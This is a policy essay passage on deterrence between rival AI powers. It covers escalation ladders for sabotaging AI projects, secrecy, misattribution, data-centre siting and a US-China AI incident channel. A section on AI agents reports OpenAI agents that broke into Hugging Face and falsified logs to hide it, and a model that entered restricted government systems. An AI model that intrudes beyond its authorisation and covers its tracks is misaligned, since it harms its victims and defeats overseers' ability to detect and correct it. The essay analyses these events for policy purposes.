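| Measure | Can one state do it alone? | What it costs that state |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantle some of its own chips or data centres | Yes | Income from AI services and probably part of its lead |
| Keep its own data centres out of bunkers and off ships | Yes | Protection against attack, and some against theft |
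| Delete its own most capable models | Yes, but it could hardly prove it | Everything those models earn or discover, and possibly its whole lead |
| Restrict the rival's supply of chips | Yes, if it controls enough of the supply | Lost sales, more hostility, and a rival with a reason to make its own chips |
| Prepare its response in advance | Yes | Money, and less time to check whether an alarm is false |
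| Cut chip production worldwide | No | Slower growth in every industry that uses the chips |

Only chip restrictions lengthen the rival's breakout time, while preparing a response in advance shortens the time the state needs to react to a breakout. Both measures can look hostile. The first three measures are more reassuring, but a government that fears its rival will be reluctant to take them unless the rival does the same. The most useful limits on breakout time are therefore likely to need an agreement, even though a state can threaten sabotage without one.

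## Whether sabotage can be kept from escalating

A state that has to keep sabotaging its rival's AI project risks war each time. It might accept a 5% chance that one act starts a war, but ten such acts carry about a 40% chance. Barnett and Scher leave open whether sabotage would prompt further escalation, though they rate the risk of war in such a standoff as high.

MAIM's supporters hope to limit that risk with an escalation ladder, an ordered set of responses from mild to severe. The idea comes from Cold War strategy. In 1965 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a ladder with 44 rungs, from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war.

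### Five steps from protest to attack

A ladder for AI projects can be much shorter:

| Step | Would the target notice? | Whom would it blame? | How might it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest and sanctions | Yes | The state that announced them | Sanctions of its own, or talks |
| Covert interference | Perhaps not, since it can look like a fault | A rival, a criminal, an employee or nobody | Better security, or covert interference of its own |
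| Open cyber disruption | Yes, within hours | Probably its main rival, perhaps wrongly | Cyberattacks, perhaps on easier targets |
| Attack on power or supply | Yes, and so would the public | Its main rival, especially in a crisis | Attacks on the rival's power or trade |
| Physical attack | Yes, at once | Usually whoever launched the weapons | Military retaliation, perhaps against targets unrelated to AI |

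The United States has already taken the first step, because it has restricted China's supply of AI chips for years. China therefore couldn't infer from another round of restrictions that Washington found a particular project intolerable, unless Washington said so.

The example ladder by Hendrycks and colleagues begins with espionage and has no step for protest. It also puts an attack on a data centre on the same step as an attack on the power plant that supplies it. But a power plant may also supply homes and hospitals, and a government whose citizens have died in a blackout will be under much more pressure to retaliate than one whose training run has failed.

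The victim of sabotage may retaliate at a different level of escalation or against a different kind of target. Iran apparently responded to Stuxnet, which damaged its centrifuges, by disrupting the websites of American banks and wiping about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco.

### When secrecy calms a crisis

During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials found out but kept quiet because they feared public anger would force them to widen the war. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson uses this and other cases to argue that rivals sometimes cooperate in hiding a conflict to keep it limited.

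In Korea, the American government knew what the Soviet Union was doing, though the public did not. By contrast, a target that never discovers the sabotage has no reason to retaliate, but it also has no reason to stop the work being sabotaged.

Hidden sabotage can deter a rival, but only after the rival has failed often enough to suspect it. Suppose 20% of A's training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and 80% would fail if B were sabotaging them. A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is doing so. After one unexplained failure, A should raise that estimate to 31% and put the chance that its next run fails at 38%. As in the earlier example of denial, A gives up only when it thinks failure is more likely than success, so it tries again. After a second failure in a row, the chance that the next run fails rises to 58%, and A gives up.

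MAIM's supporters want sabotage to be both disguised and understood as a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it an advantage that training can fail for ordinary reasons, because this gives cover to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if other communication fails, early escalations "act as a message that a line has been crossed". Sabotage is less likely to convey that message if the rival can mistake it for an ordinary fault.

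B could solve this by privately telling A what it had done. A's leaders would then know that the threat was real, and could back down without humiliation. But B would have to reveal enough to be believed, which would help A repair the weakness.

The secret would also be harder to keep than in Korea, because the target might be a private company with thousands of employees. American rules require a listed company, such as Anthropic, to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material, although the attorney general can allow a delay for national security.

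Secrecy can also make a crisis worse. An intruder who breaks into a network to spy may be able to disrupt it too, so a state that discovers the intrusion can't easily tell which its rival intended. In quiet times it may assume espionage, but if troops are already moving, it may assume that an attack is about to begin. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis similarly argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that cyber operations can relieve pressure in calmer times but add to it in an acute crisis.

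### What war games and surveys suggest

Most research on cyber operations has found less escalation than one might fear. In *Cyber and Crisis Escalation* (2017), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider examined war games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016. In five of the six games, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They said they held back for fear of escalation. Players who suffered cyberattacks also tended not to respond with force.

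Schneider and Sarah Kreps then tested the American public's reaction in a survey experiment, *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019). Respondents were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack on the United States than after a conventional or nuclear attack that did similar harm. This supports the preference under MAIM for disabling a project by cyberattack, since the target's public may tolerate it better than a missile strike that does the same damage.

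A larger game gives more reason to worry. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 580 players act in teams as the leaders of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. Some teams had a secret cyber weapon they could use against the rival's nuclear command systems, and some learned that their own systems were vulnerable. Vulnerability did not generally drive teams to use nuclear weapons first, but teams with the cyber weapon were readily tempted to use it. MAIM's supporters want states to prepare more cyberattacks on AI projects, which could create the same temptation.

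The evidence from real events is also mixed. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an air strike and the United States attacked Iranian military computers instead. No war followed. A month earlier, Israel had bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

This evidence may not apply to AI projects. A country can restore a bank's website in days, but leaders who believe superintelligence will decide their country's future may see the loss of their leading AI project as closer to losing a war. The tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, in which players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, are closer to this situation, but players who risk nothing may be bolder than real leaders.

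### Blaming the wrong state

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it. But the target may still want to hit back, and then identifying the right state matters a great deal.

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them.

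Some attackers mislead investigators on purpose. When Russian military hackers disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, they left false clues that pointed to North Korea. A third country that wanted to weaken both the United States and China could sabotage an AI project in one and leave clues that pointed to the other.

A catalytic war is one that a third party sets off between two others. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* describes how little it may take to alarm a government. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan had them too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious.

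### AI agents that break in without orders

Since the summer of 2026, a state looking for the culprit behind an attack has also had to consider AI agents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the nearly 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. In June, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

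The victims were a company and a friendly government, and no state is publicly known to have mistaken either intrusion for sabotage. But EconoTimes cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that a government could misread a technical event as an attack. This could plausibly happen between rivals in an AI race. If American agents broke into a Chinese AI laboratory and falsified its logs, China would see an intruder from a leading American company targeting a strategic project and covering its tracks, which could look the same as deliberate sabotage.

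Suppose China would normally put the chance that such an intrusion was deliberate at 20%, and thinks a saboteur would hide its traces 90% of the time and a runaway agent 30% of the time. If it found falsified logs, it should raise its estimate to 43%. In a crisis, it might start at 50%, and the same evidence should raise its estimate to 75%.

The American government might be unable to explain an attack because it might not know who was responsible. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the company discovered on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible. If a rival had demanded an explanation during that week, American officials could have sincerely denied any involvement, and the later discovery would have made them look like liars.

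A state that sabotaged a rival on purpose could also blame a runaway agent, and the rival might accept that explanation to avoid a fight. This could calm the crisis, but it would weaken the threat of sabotage.

### Announcing the ladder

A state can publish the steps by which it would escalate without anyone else's agreement. It could say that it will answer a certain kind of project first with a protest, then with cyber disruption, and only much later with force. Its rival is then less likely to mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

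The drawback of a precise threshold is that the rival learns how far it can safely go. If B announces that it will disrupt any training run above 10²⁶ operations, A can stop at 9 × 10²⁵ and improve the model by other means. Likewise, if B promises to answer cyberattacks only with cyberattacks, A can launch one without fearing missiles.

Hendrycks and Khoja therefore favour some ambiguity, combined with talks that gradually make the lines clearer. They point out that laws often rely on vague terms such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. But courts clarify what "reasonable" means case by case, and people who guess wrong can appeal, while two rival states have no court above them to do this. A vague line discourages moves just below it, but makes it more likely that a state will cross it by mistake.

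B could combine the two by saying precisely what alarms it without specifying how it would respond. A would then know what to avoid but could not calculate exactly how much each violation would hurt it.

### Climbing slowly and getting back down

A state can also decide alone not to skip steps. An example with invented numbers shows what it might gain. B wants to stop A's project, and each step either stops it, starts a war or does neither, in which case B moves to the next:

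| Step | Project stops | War starts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest and sanctions | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Covert interference | 30% | 2% | 68% |
| Open cyber disruption | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Physical attack | 70% | 30% | 0% |

If B goes straight to a physical attack, the chance of war is 30%. If it takes the steps in order, the chance is about 17%, because A often gives up before B reaches the last one. But much of that reduction depends on A staying calm. If the earlier steps made A so angry that the chance of war doubled at each of the last two steps, the total chance would be about 29%.

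Gradual escalation also takes time. If AI has taken over the research and breakout takes only five weeks, B may have to choose between skipping steps and acting too late.

The example escalation ladder by Hendrycks and colleagues has no matching steps for de-escalation. B could add them on its own, for instance by promising to end its interference once inspectors confirm that A has paused. Sanctions are the easiest step to reverse, because a government can lift them in a day. It can't return a stolen model, and rebuilding a destroyed data centre could take years. De-escalation is therefore easier if the early steps do damage that the attacker can undo.

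A also has to believe that the sabotage will stop, which brings back the commitment problem. Both leaders also need a way to present the outcome at home. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba. The United States also secretly promised to remove its missiles from Turkey, so President Kennedy did not appear to have given in to a threat.

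### Data centres away from cities

The proposal to build large data centres far from cities follows the superpowers' practice of putting missile silos in remote places. A state can do this alone for new data centres, but existing ones are harder to move, and the world's largest cluster is in northern Virginia, close to Washington.

Putting data centres far from cities would mean fewer deaths in an attack, but it could also make an attack more likely. Suppose an attack on an urban data centre would kill 2,000 people and have a 50% chance of starting a war, so a rival has a 1% chance of attacking. An attack on a remote site would kill 50 people and have a 30% chance of starting a war, so the chance that the rival attacks rises to 10%. Moving to the remote site would then cut the expected deaths from the attack itself from 20 to five, but raise the chance of war from 0.5% to 3%. If the rival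 were equally likely to attack either site, moving would reduce both the expected deaths and the chance of war.

The remaining proposal is to confine any response to AI facilities. A state can adopt this rule on its own, but it can't be sure the effects will stay within those facilities, as the first attacks on commercial data centres showed.

### The Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centres

On March 1, 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began a new war against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which assesses data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

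Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it did work for the American military. Amazon declined to comment. Whatever the site's military role, the attacks interrupted banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service across the Gulf. Amazon divides its Emirates region into three separate zones so that two can continue if one fails, but the drones disabled two of them.

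AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), published that week, described the disruption as localised and limited. But sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Some customers had lost data permanently, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*.

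The attacks are weak evidence of whether striking a data centre would start a war, because the war had already begun. They are better evidence of how owners respond. Hindustan Times reports that Emirati officials have suggested building data centres underground and placing drone defences beside them. OpenAI has still not signed a lease at a huge complex planned for Abu Dhabi. MAIM's supporters want states to agree not to harden their data centres, but these attacks, made during an ordinary war, led a government to consider hardening its own.

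AI data centres would be even more tempting targets, because they tend to be far larger than the sites Iran hit and each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion. If a data centre also served the armed forces, its owner could mistake a limited attack on it for the start of a wider war.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A government with a direct channel for quickly asking its rival what has happened is less likely to retaliate against the wrong state. The United States and China have been trying to set up such a channel for AI since 2023, when they held their first high-level talks on its dangers. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).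 The two countries still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency channel revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion. Five days later the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to establish a channel for incidents, and China confirmed this the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The main difference between them is that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence", and neither statement defines an incident.

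When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi Jinping called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel, what either side should report or what should happen after an alert. By late November, neither government had announced that the channel was working.

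Even if leaders agree to talk, their governments may lack people who can judge what the talks should cover. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that unless government agencies can evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. Either government could introduce such a rule alone. Without one, American officials might learn too late that a company's AI agents had broken into a Chinese network.

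The threshold matters most for intrusions that look like sabotage. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as shutting down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, neither side might have to report an agent that broke into a rival's AI laboratory and did no damage elsewhere, although the rival could easily take this for sabotage.

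In the example of the falsified logs, a prompt warning would help. During a crisis, China thought there was a 75% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. Suppose the United States would send a warning after 80% of real accidents, but would send a false one after 20% of deliberate attacks, as cover. A warning would then lower China's estimate to 43%. But if the channel existed and no warning came, the estimate would rise to 92%. A working channel therefore makes silence more suspicious, even when a government is silent only because its own company has not yet discovered the accident.

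A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined the American defence secretary's request for a call.
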